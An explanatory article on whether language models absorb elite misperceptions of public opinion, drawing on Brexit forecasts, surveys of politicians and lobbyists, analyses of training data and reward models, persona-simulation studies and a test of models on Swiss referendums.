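# Do language models inherit elite blind spots when forecasting political and social events?

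## What an elite blind spot is and how a model could have one

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Researchers, companies and campaigns now use these models to forecast elections, estimate public opinion and stand in for survey respondents. Educated people writing online produced much of the text the models learned from, so the models' predictions may lean toward what such people believe or expect and away from what the wider public thinks or does. An elite skew is prediction error in that direction. Elites are people with much education, income or political influence, though some studies count degree holders and others count politicians or experts.

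Human elites also misjudge the public, and political scientists have measured by how much. The British referendum of June 2016 on leaving the European Union is a convenient first case because many informed people made numerical forecasts beforehand.

### The Brexit forecasts

Three weeks before the Brexit referendum, *Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum* (Jennings and Fisher, 2016) reported a survey of 596 academics, journalists, pollsters and other politics specialists. About 87% thought Remain was more likely to win, and 5% thought Leave was. Among the 33 journalists, 97% thought Remain was more likely to win. On average, respondents predicted that Remain would win by 55% to 45%. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, according to European Sources Online's *The EU Referendum, 23 June 2016* (2016).

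On the eve of the vote Fisher and Shorrocks (2016), in *Final combined EU Referendum forecast*, gathered every usable forecast they knew of. These are some of their figures:

| Source of forecast | Predicted Remain share | Probability that Remain wins |
|---|---|---|
| Betting markets | 53.5% | 76.7% |
| Volunteer forecasters | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Experts | 55.1% | 62.0% |
| Citizens | 52.0% | 55.2% |
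| Polls | 50.6% | 55.6% |

The citizens' probability is the percentage of people in representative surveys who thought Remain would win, with the don't-knows split evenly. This crude measure came closer to the truth than the experts or the markets did. The experts' probability came from the survey that Jennings and Fisher had closed three weeks earlier, so it was somewhat out of date.

The expectation of a Remain win lasted longest in the markets. Tom Auld, a finance researcher at Cambridge, reports that betting odds implied about a 10% chance of Leave just after voting closed, although a poll that day had Remain ahead by only 51.6% to 48.4%, well within sampling error. Results then arrived from 382 areas over several hours, and eight of the first ten were better for Leave than expected. Auld estimates that bettors and currency traders took about three hours too long to absorb the news. Their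 prices made sense only if a surprise in one area was almost no guide to the areas still counting, but in British elections such surprises tend to be shared across areas. Bettors are not an elite by any usual definition, though those who bet more money have more influence on the odds.

Some of this error was clearly not peculiar to elites. The British Polling Council found that every final poll by its members had overstated Remain, including those within the usual margin of error (Research Live, 2016). Experts read polls, so they inherited part of their mistake from the public's own survey answers. But the experts' predicted Remain share was 4.5 points above the polling average and three points above the citizens' prediction, which put it further from the result than either. That excess looks like an elite blind spot. Jennings and Fisher had warned that agreement among experts might be a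 sign of "groupthink", since a similar panel had failed to foresee the Conservative majority of 2015.

The experts deserve some credit for being unsure. When asked for a probability instead of a winner, they gave Leave a 38% chance on average, while betting odds implied 26% or less. Giving a 38% chance to something that then happens is not much of a mistake.

### What elites get wrong about the public

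Forecasting a referendum involves guessing turnout, late swings and the weather as well as public opinion. A cleaner test is to ask elites what percentage of the public holds a view and compare their answers with a large survey.

In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state legislators and candidates for state legislatures to estimate what share of people in their own district would agree with a statement. They collected the estimates in 2012 and 2014, and compared those from 2014 with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording.

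| Statement (2014) | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% | −7.0 |
| Ban assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% | −18.5 |
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% | −35.8 |
| Grant legal status to certain illegal immigrants | 45.9% | 37.2% | −8.7 |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55.3% | 46.0% | −9.3 |
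| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38.2% | 50.1% | +12.0 |
| Let employers refuse birth control cover on religious grounds | 43.6% | 47.1% | +3.6 |

Politicians underestimated support for the first five statements, which are liberal, and overestimated support for the last two, which are conservative. In every case, they thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were. Republicans were further off than Democrats, but Democrats erred in the same direction on nearly every issue, and underestimated support for background checks by 32 points. Wishful thinking is therefore a poor explanation on its own, since Democratic politicians had no reason to wish for conservative voters.

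Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudge their districts because of who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. A politician who judges the district by letters, calls and town-hall meetings will therefore think it more conservative than it is. Broockman and Skovron add that the error could shrink or reverse if a different group became the vocal one, and that the protests of the Trump presidency might have this effect.

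Politicians in more liberal districts did give more liberal estimates, and the relationship was close to a straight line, but the whole line sat too low. Broockman and Skovron call this an "intercept shift". It matters for judging language models because a set of estimates can correlate highly with the truth across places and still be skewed by a similar amount everywhere.

Unelected elites make a different mistake. They overestimate how much the public agrees with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, surveyed lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and others whose work brings them close to government. According to Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics*, 3,743 of them replied, about 5% of those invited, and their estimates of public support differed from the results of a survey of 1,098 likely voters by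 13.7 points on average. The errors followed each respondent's own views rather than a single ideological direction. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that respondents overestimated support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 points and underestimated support for policies they strongly opposed by about the same amount. Party, occupation and choice of news sources made little difference to the effect.

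This result calls for some caution because the study had a 5% response rate and covered ten policies, most of them associated with the Democratic Party. However, Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main findings with the original code in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*. The findings largely held up when they substituted a separate national survey for the measure of public opinion and tried other statistical models.

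Furnas guesses that elected and unelected elites differ because politicians regularly hear from a vocal and rather conservative part of the public, while lobbyists and officials mostly do not and so rely on their own opinions. He has not tested this, and he adds that the choice of issues may explain some of the difference.

Ordinary people misread each other as well. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found in *Americans experience a false social reality* that 80–90% of Americans underestimated public support for major climate policies. Fornaro (2025) found in *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens* that Americans underestimated support for abortion access in most of the circumstances she asked about, and that people who called themselves "pro-life" accounted for most of the error. A model that underestimates support for a climate policy might therefore be repeating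 a misconception that most Americans share. Calling that error an elite skew would require evidence that it matches the misconceptions of elites in particular.

A model with an elite skew would not necessarily overestimate liberal opinion, even though educated professionals are often more liberal than the public on some questions. The politicians in Broockman and Skovron's surveys thought the public was more conservative than it was, and Furnas and LaPira's respondents erred in whichever direction they already leaned. On a few policies, elites in both parties made the same errors, which are hard to classify as left or right. Furnas reports that both Democrats and Republicans overestimated the popularity of a carbon tax and underestimated that of clean-energy subsidies for people on low incomes.

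### Preference and expectation

A model could absorb elites' opinions about what ought to happen or their beliefs about what will happen. In the preference form of elite skew, the model's predictions overstate public support for what elites favour. In the expectation form, its predictions follow what elites expect, whether or not they want it.

Furnas and LaPira's respondents show the preference form in humans, and the Brexit campaign shows the expectation form. *The UK's referendum on EU membership of June 2016* (Fisher and Renwick, 2018) describes an assumption shared by campaigners, pollsters and commentators that undecided voters drift toward the status quo as polling day approaches. David Cameron, the prime minister, relied on it when he promised the referendum. The Leave campaign believed it too, even though it favoured Remain, and so tried to present leaving as the safe option.

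An elite expectation can rest on a real pattern, as this rule did, and still fail in a particular case. Fisher and Renwick find that voters who were unsure what Brexit would bring were more likely to back the status quo than voters who thought it would change nothing. But other considerations, above all the expectation that immigration would fall, outweighed this effect, and the polls showed no overall movement toward Remain.

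Brexit alone cannot separate the two forms, since most of the British political establishment both wanted and expected Remain. The two forms diverge in an example from American state politics. In 2012, Democratic candidates estimated support for universal healthcare in their districts at 52%, when it was nearly 60%. A model that projected those politicians' enthusiasm for the policy onto the public would give an estimate above 60%, while a model that adopted their beliefs about voters would give one near 52%. Both would be elite skews, but in opposite directions, so a model that had absorbed some of each might reach the right answer by accident.

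Both forms differ from the elite-public gap, which is the difference between elites' own answers and the public's answers to the same question. In *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter*, Furnas and LaPira (2021) measured such a gap by asking both groups for their own views, without using a model. The gap shows which way a model with the preference form of skew should err. Without it, nobody can tell whether an error leans toward elites or merely toward the left.

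### Opinion, estimate and forecast

People who worry that a model is politically biased often mean that it gives left-leaning answers when someone asks for its view. That is one of three quite different things a user can request:

- the model's own opinion ("Should the government ban assault rifles?");
- its estimate of public opinion ("What percentage of Americans would ban assault rifles?");
- its forecast of an event ("Will a ban pass in next year's referendum?").

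Many studies examine the first kind of answer. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), for example, found that the models it covered gave left-leaning answers on average. For estimates, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared polling with models' predictions of how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also covered estimates, having models predict how Americans' answers to poll questions would divide.

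A political lean in a model's opinions does not show that its estimates are wrong. Opinions and estimates answer different questions, and only the estimates have a right answer. A political scientist can favour a ban on assault rifles and still know exactly how many voters disagree. Even when there is an error, the lean may not reveal its direction. The Democratic politicians in Broockman and Skovron's surveys stood to the left of many of their constituents but thought those constituents were further to the right than they were. Someone guessing from the politicians' own views would have expected the opposite error. A model that declines to give any opinion may also produce skewed estimates if the articles it learned from misdescribe the public.

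An accurate estimate of opinion also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Opinion can change before the vote, and not everyone who holds an opinion votes. The experts Jennings and Fisher surveyed expected a turnout of 61%, but it was 72.2%. A forecaster who had a perfect poll but expected 61% turnout could still have predicted the wrong result.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Ben Recht (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raises the related question of whether polls are measurements or forecasts. He points out that a ballot count is a definite quantity that will exist on a certain date, while the percentage of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real. That percentage depends on how the pollster words the question, who picks up the phone and how the pollster adjusts for everyone who did not. Pollsters already use predictive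 models for that adjustment. Recht sees nothing wrong with going further and interviewing nobody to make a forecast, provided the prediction is good. He is much less comfortable with doing this for a measurement, because it is unclear what simulating the public would measure.

His distinction determines what counts as an error. The outcome settles whether a forecast was right, but an estimate of opinion can usually be checked only against another survey, which has errors of its own. A model that matched the British polling average on 22 June 2016, with Remain on 50.6%, would have had no error as an estimate of the polls, but as a forecast of the next day's referendum it would have been 2.5 points too favourable to Remain. Even the polling average is disputed as a measure of opinion at the time. *Leave was always in the lead* (Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley, 2016) adjusted 121 polls for differences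 in method and concluded that Leave had almost certainly been ahead for the whole of the last month. Imperfect polling can explain a three-point gap between estimate and survey, but not a gap of 36 points, as with American politicians and background checks.

### How a model comes to make a prediction

Developers build a language model in two stages. First, they train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. After each attempt, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. In the second stage, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using further examples and, often, ratings that people give to its answers.

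An elite skew could enter at either stage. Educated people write a disproportionate share of articles, reports and long online posts, so the training text overrepresents their preferences, their predictions and their descriptions of what ordinary voters want. If British political commentary in June 2016 resembled the expert survey, predictions of a Remain win outnumbered predictions of a Leave win by about 17 to one. A model that learned only from that commentary would probably have predicted Remain. But the same newspapers also printed polls showing a near tie, and a model that gave weight to those polls could have done better than the columnists. Post-training may then push the model toward answers that raters prefer or that fit the company's guidelines. An elite skew is therefore plausible enough to look for, but not inevitable.

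Users get predictions from a model in several ways. The simplest is to ask a direct question, which the model answers from what it learned in training. In a search-assisted forecast, the model first looks up recent news and polls. This keeps it current but adds another way for elite commentary to reach it. A third method uses simulated respondents, which Recht and others call silicon samples. The researcher gives the model a persona, such as a 58-year-old Republican without a degree who lives in Ohio, and has it answer a survey as that person would. Thousands of these answers, weighted to match the population, produce an estimate of public opinion, or an election forecast if the question is about voting. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's detailed answers.

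Where a skew would show up depends on the method. A model asked directly about the public might give a pundit's view of it. A model asked to answer as a Republican without a degree might instead give the answer an educated writer would invent for that person, which is a different kind of error.

With any method, researchers must also watch for contamination, which occurs when the outcome is already in the model's training text or search results. For example, any current model's answer that Leave won the 2016 Brexit referendum comes from memory, so it isn't evidence about the model's ability to predict.

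### Measuring a lean

Finding a lean requires knowing the direction of the errors. The signed error of a prediction is the prediction minus the outcome, so it is positive when the prediction was too high. The experts' signed error on the Remain share was 55.1 − 48.1 = +7.0 points, compared with +3.9 for the citizens and +2.5 for the polls.

Most studies of accuracy report something else, the root-mean-square error or RMSE. One squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root:

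RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

Squaring gives large errors extra weight and removes the sign. That is a sensible way to summarise how far off a forecaster typically is, but it hides exactly what one needs to know about a skew. Take two forecasters who each estimate public support for four policies that elites favour:

| Policy | Actual support | Forecaster A | A's error | Forecaster B | B's error |
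|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% | +4 | 52% | +4 |
| 2 | 52% | 56% | +4 | 48% | −4 |
| 3 | 45% | 49% | +4 | 49% | +4 |
| 4 | 55% | 59% | +4 | 51% | −4 |
| Mean signed error | | | +4 | | 0 |
| RMSE | | | 4 | | 4 |

A and B both have an RMSE of 4 points, but only A leans toward the elite side. The squared RMSE equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. The squared RMSE of 16 comes entirely from the squared mean error for A and from the variance for B.

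Averaging over many policies brings B close to the truth but doesn't bring A any closer. Political scientists once hoped that politicians' misreadings of the public would cancel out across a legislature, as B's errors do across policies. Broockman and Skovron objected that politicians share a source of bad information, which makes their errors more like A's. Asking the same model the same question a thousand times has the same problem, since all the answers come from one source.

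The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting contest, the 1,740 people who answered *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016) finished at 75% for Remain. Remain lost, so their score is (0.75 − 0)² = 0.56. The betting markets score 0.59, the experts 0.38 and the citizens 0.30.

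The experts predicted vote share less accurately than the betting markets, but they got a better Brier score because they were less confident. Neither ranking is the correct one, since the two scores measure different things, and one event is far too few to judge a forecaster by. Like the RMSE, the Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error. Someone who was confident of Leave in a vote that Remain won could also score 0.59.

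Even signed errors mislead if their signs don't track the bias being measured. In Broockman and Skovron's 2014 table, a simple average of the seven errors is about −9 points, which suggests that politicians underestimate support for policies in general. If errors toward the conservative side are counted as positive, the average is about +13.5 points. The averages differ because "yes" was the liberal answer to five statements and the conservative answer to two, so some errors cancelled each other in the first average. To measure an elite skew, the sign has to show whether each error is toward or away from the elite position, which may be liberal on one question and conservative on the next. This requires data on what elites and the public each think about every question. A regression can then test whether a model's errors follow the gap between them.

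## What training puts into a model's political views

A regression like that could detect an elite skew but would not explain it. The usual explanation has three causes: educated people write most of the text, developers keep the text that looks most like educated writing, and the people who rate a model's answers reward views like their own. The evidence is good for parts of this explanation and thin for others. Almost all of it concerns the opinions models give when asked, not their predictions.

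### Who writes the text, and which text developers keep

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, reviewed research on the sources developers relied on most: Wikipedia, books, news and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit. Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas, and a small number of them write most of its content. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative. In an open copy of the Reddit-based collection used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents. The four largest sources were the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, though the top ten also included the *Daily Mail*, which is not an elite newspaper.

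This evidence is indirect because web pages seldom include information about their authors, such as whether they have degrees. Gururangan and colleagues instead studied what happens when developers filter the web. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI used a classifier that scored each page by how closely it resembled Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, because they could match each school to census data on the wealth and education of the surrounding area.

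Articles from richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but the individual effects were modest. The average quality score rose by one point with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or with each doubling of home values. Subject matter made a much larger difference. An opinion piece wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, so it did not select for accuracy.

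Not every developer filters this way. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists several large collections built without a quality filter, including RefinedWeb and the original Dolma. The school newspapers therefore show how one influential filter could favour educated writers, but not that it changed any model's politics.

### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from six datasets used to train three open models. They had two other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

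| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Post-training of OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
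| DPO mix | Post-training of OLMo 3 on preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio is highest in the post-training data, although politics makes up a smaller share of that data. The labelling models tended to mislabel left-leaning articles as neutral, so the true ratios may be higher. Three of the pre-training sets also contain more articles from left-leaning news outlets than from right-leaning ones, a comparison that doesn't need a labelling model.

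These figures offer little support for the idea that filtering produces the left lean. Dolmino is more heavily filtered than Dolma but has a slightly lower ratio, while RefinedWeb and The Pile, which Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, have higher ratios. The comparison is rough because the collections differ in other ways, but if filtering brought in the politics of educated areas, the more heavily filtered collections should have higher ratios.

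Ceron and colleagues then compared each dataset's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the stance of the model trained on it. The models answered 239 statements, each in 72 versions, from European voting-advice questionnaires, which match voters to parties. The average correlation between dataset and model stances was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was at least 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after the first post-training stage, which suggests that most of the pattern formed before post-training. For Pythia, it was 0.66, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

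The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only eight issues per model. The four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have shown an association, not a cause.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared models' views with both pre-training data and public opinion. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, each with a survey of at least 1,500 Americans. For each case, they searched five pre-training collections for relevant documents and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The answers of eight models tracked the documents but did not correlate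 strongly with surveyed opinion. We would expect this if models absorb the views of people who write about court cases, a small part of the public. However, only two of the eight models were trained on exactly the collections that Xu and colleagues searched.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' political leanings and their post-training data, but Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 and above. The two studies used different models and topics, and Ceron and colleagues could follow only one model family through every stage of training.

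Neither study measured the writers' education or income. Left-leaning text may well come disproportionately from graduates, but counting left- and right-leaning documents can't show where elites of both parties differ from the public. One example is the carbon tax, whose popularity Democratic and Republican elites both overestimated.

### Which Americans the models resembled

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, connected models' opinions with education and income. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys. The results describe models that are long out of date, but researchers still use the method and often cite the findings.

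Instead of collecting a single answer, Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. This gives a distribution, such as 40% for A and 30% for B, which they compared with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups. Their measure of difference is the Wasserstein distance: the least probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the answer scale. Moving an answer from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" costs one step, and moving it to "not at all" costs three. For a question with N options:

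alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The average over all questions is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for complete opposition. These are some of the scores by family income:

| Model | Type | Under $30,000 | $100,000 or more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.833 | 0.807 | −0.026 |
| davinci | Base | 0.801 | 0.777 | −0.024 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.828 | 0.797 | −0.031 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Post-trained | 0.813 | 0.790 | −0.023 |
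| text-davinci-001 | Post-trained | 0.716 | 0.710 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | Post-trained | 0.758 | 0.764 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | Post-trained | 0.692 | 0.708 | +0.016 |

Base models most resembled people with low incomes and less education, along with moderates, Protestants and Catholics. This counts against the theory that text by educated people gives a model educated people's opinions. Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's post-trained models instead resembled people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. But in the full income figures, the reversal in income is small and appears in only two of the five post-trained models. AI21's post-trained model behaved like the base models.

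Text-davinci-003 also matched the opinions of every income group less closely than davinci did, though the drop was smaller for the rich than for the poor. One reason for the overall drop is that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. It therefore gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans has ever done.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the new pattern matched the raters OpenAI had described hiring, who were mostly young and had college degrees. They did not claim that the raters caused it, because OpenAI had not made public the data and raters behind its commercial models. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did not fit the pattern on religion, where they gave conservative answers. A rival account called "machine bias" holds that models' errors vary by topic without following any social group. Telling the models to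 answer as members of a group helped somewhat but left the disparities in place. Training on survey answers, as in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), reduced errors for both college graduates and people who had not finished high school.

The alignment score can make a base model look representative merely because the model spreads its answers evenly across the options. Suppose 40% of a group choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A model that gives 100% to A, the group's most common answer, scores 0.67, while a model that gives every option 25%, regardless of the group, scores 0.83. Ada was the smallest of the nine models, about a five-hundredth of davinci's size, yet it had the highest score for low-income Americans. If poorer people's answers are more evenly spread than richer people's, this effect alone could explain some of the resemblance.

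A model can appear to share a country's opinions without having learned them from that country's text. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the opinions of a recent OLMo model with surveys from 66 countries and regions, and Mongolia was the second-closest match. The model had learned from virtually no Mongolian text. It matched Mongolia because Mongolians' answers were close to an even spread. Base models can also have habits that look like opinions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions.

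### Whether raters are responsible

If raters pass on their views, those views should show up in the reward model, a program that learns to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. Many developers use one to train the assistant. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven openly available reward models score the answers to 493 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had compiled. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 were also among the closest matches.

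That is the opposite of what the educated-rater theory predicts, and anyone who blames educated raters for an elite skew has to explain it. The result doesn't refute the theory for commercial assistants, whose reward models may be different. Elle also used the same alignment score that favours evenly spread answers, and the seven reward models' rankings correlated much less for education groups (0.42 on average) than for income groups (0.91).

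Post-training can shift a model's political views even when nobody's political opinions shaped the training. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training often changed models' scores on political questionnaires significantly, whatever the new training text contained. A shift after post-training is therefore weak evidence about the opinions of the people whose ratings were used in training.

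The increase in neutral answers after post-training is easier to attribute to developers' intentions. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. This may hide a model's political lean without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that altered one model's internal activity in directions linked to partisan language. On a prompt about diversity policies, the base version produced dismissive rhetoric or progressive advocacy, depending on the direction, while the post-trained version kept writing balanced text. The partisan associations were still inside the model and could in principle affect its estimates of public opinion, even when those estimates read as impartial.

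Newer assistants still lean left when they take positions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight models between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

### How post-training changes simulated people

When a model simulates respondents, its own opinions matter less than whether it can set them aside. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues tested this in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025), using base and post-trained versions of six open models. Each prompt described a person, such as a Christian or a Republican, who liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group. The model then had to give that person's opinion of the group.

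With identical prompts, base models moralised in about 1% of replies and post-trained models in about 40%. Clearer instructions reduced the moralising, but the opinions themselves still differed substantially. Base models gave an opinion consistent with the persona nearly 80% of the time, almost 20 percentage points more often than post-trained models. A third of the prompts called for dislike, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with 9% for the post-trained models. When the groups were political parties, however, the two types gave opinions and kept them consistent with the persona at almost the same rates, which is somewhat reassuring for people who want to simulate voters.

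In a second experiment, Lyman and colleagues gave the models the characteristics of 1,322 survey respondents, asked for four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans, and compared the answers with those of the real respondents. Post-trained models followed the instructions better than base models, and their answers revealed the persona's party about as clearly as the human answers did, which base models generally failed to achieve. But the post-trained models' answers were too positive and too mild compared with the human ones. The human respondents described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced that difference in the models' answers.

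Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is always better, but their results suggest that an electorate simulated with assistants would be more polite than the real one. This politeness could look like an elite skew on questions where many people are hostile to some group and educated people disapprove of saying so. It could equally come from a company's rules against offensive text, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

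### What a model answers and what it can report

*Speak vs. Know* is relevant to how much these leanings should affect predictions. Liu and colleagues obtained opinion distributions from models in two ways. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, as Santurkar and colleagues had, and they asked the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. They call the first the model's behaviour and the second its knowledge.

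When three models were asked about people in particular countries, the most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. The written percentages were closer to the surveys, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the other method. So a model that answers like a liberal graduate may still give a reasonable estimate of how everyone else would answer, and which of the two a researcher sees depends partly on the method used.

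"Knowledge" overstates what the written percentages show, though, because they were no better overall than the answer probabilities at identifying a country's most common answer. They were better at matching the spread of opinion. On a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split among the options, real answers averaged 0.77. The written percentages were too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the answer probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. Mixing the two distributions gave a more realistic spread and moved Mongolia from second place to tenth.

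When a model's estimates of public opinion are too evenly split, the error can be mistaken for elite skew. If 20% of the public supports a policy and the model estimates 30%, the error favors the elite view whenever elites support the policy. But the model would also overestimate support for a minority view that elites despise.

### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss ballots

Most tests of political lean use questions about general policies. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) examined whether models' answers carry over to actual ballot proposals. Switzerland suits this well because its citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year and its parties publish recommendations on them.

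The first part of Barmettler's study used Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler put the 75 questions to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough of them, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. All 66 fell in a narrow area left of the parliament's centre. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens, less with parties further right, and least with the Swiss People's Party. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably, which counts against explanations based on national culture.

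For the second part, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official information on 48 Swiss national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The models had to cast their own vote, answering only Yes or No, rather than predict the result. The experiment used four languages and three levels of detail, from a short summary to the full booklet with arguments on both sides. Gemini refused to answer 98% of the short German versions, so the main analysis covers the other eight models.

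The left lean disappeared in the referendums. Compared with the Smartvote questionnaire, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points and with the Greens by 33, but agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referendums. Some of the fall comes from replacing a four-point scale with Yes or No, but that should not change which party a model agrees with most.

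For some models, the answer also depended on the language:

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
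| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% figure for Romansh is unreliable. The shifts did not match the real differences between German- and French-speaking voters.

GPT-5.4's votes matched the popular result in 97.9% of referendums and Grok's in 60.4%, with the other models in between. GPT-5.4's score may reflect memory rather than forecasting skill, because most of these referendums took place before the models' release and their results may have been in the training text. GPT-5.4 also matched 92% of the close results and gave nearly the same answers in all four languages, as a model relying on memory would. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement for votes held after a model's release, but he gives figures for only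 two models, neither of them GPT-5.4, and each had only eight such votes. Grok's votes and score together imply that between 26 and 32 of the proposals failed, so voting No every time would have matched the popular result about as often as Grok did.

### Is centrism an elite consensus?

Swiss governments work by negotiation among the main parties, so agreement with the centre may mean that models have absorbed the consensus of the political establishment. The models followed the government's official recommendation on between 48% and 89% of votes, which is the closest thing to a test of this. DeepSeek agreed with the government 89.1% of the time and with Die Mitte 88.4%. Barmettler reads this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the two figures are so close that either explanation is possible.

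A model that sides with the government and the centre parties may also be siding with the public. When most voters want the same thing as these elites, the model's agreement is not evidence that it favours elites in particular. The informative referendums are those in which voters rejected the government's advice. Barmettler argues that memorised results could not explain the move toward centrist parties, but a model that repeats past results will agree most with whichever party was most often on the winning side, and that may well be a party near the centre.

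Preferring the status quo is different from sharing an elite's views. In German, Grok voted Yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. No elite votes this way, since governments and established parties support some changes and oppose others. Barmettler suggests that this caution could explain the shift in party agreement, because left-wing parties more often recommend change. That explanation fits Grok and Mistral, but the other six models voted Yes about half the time in German.

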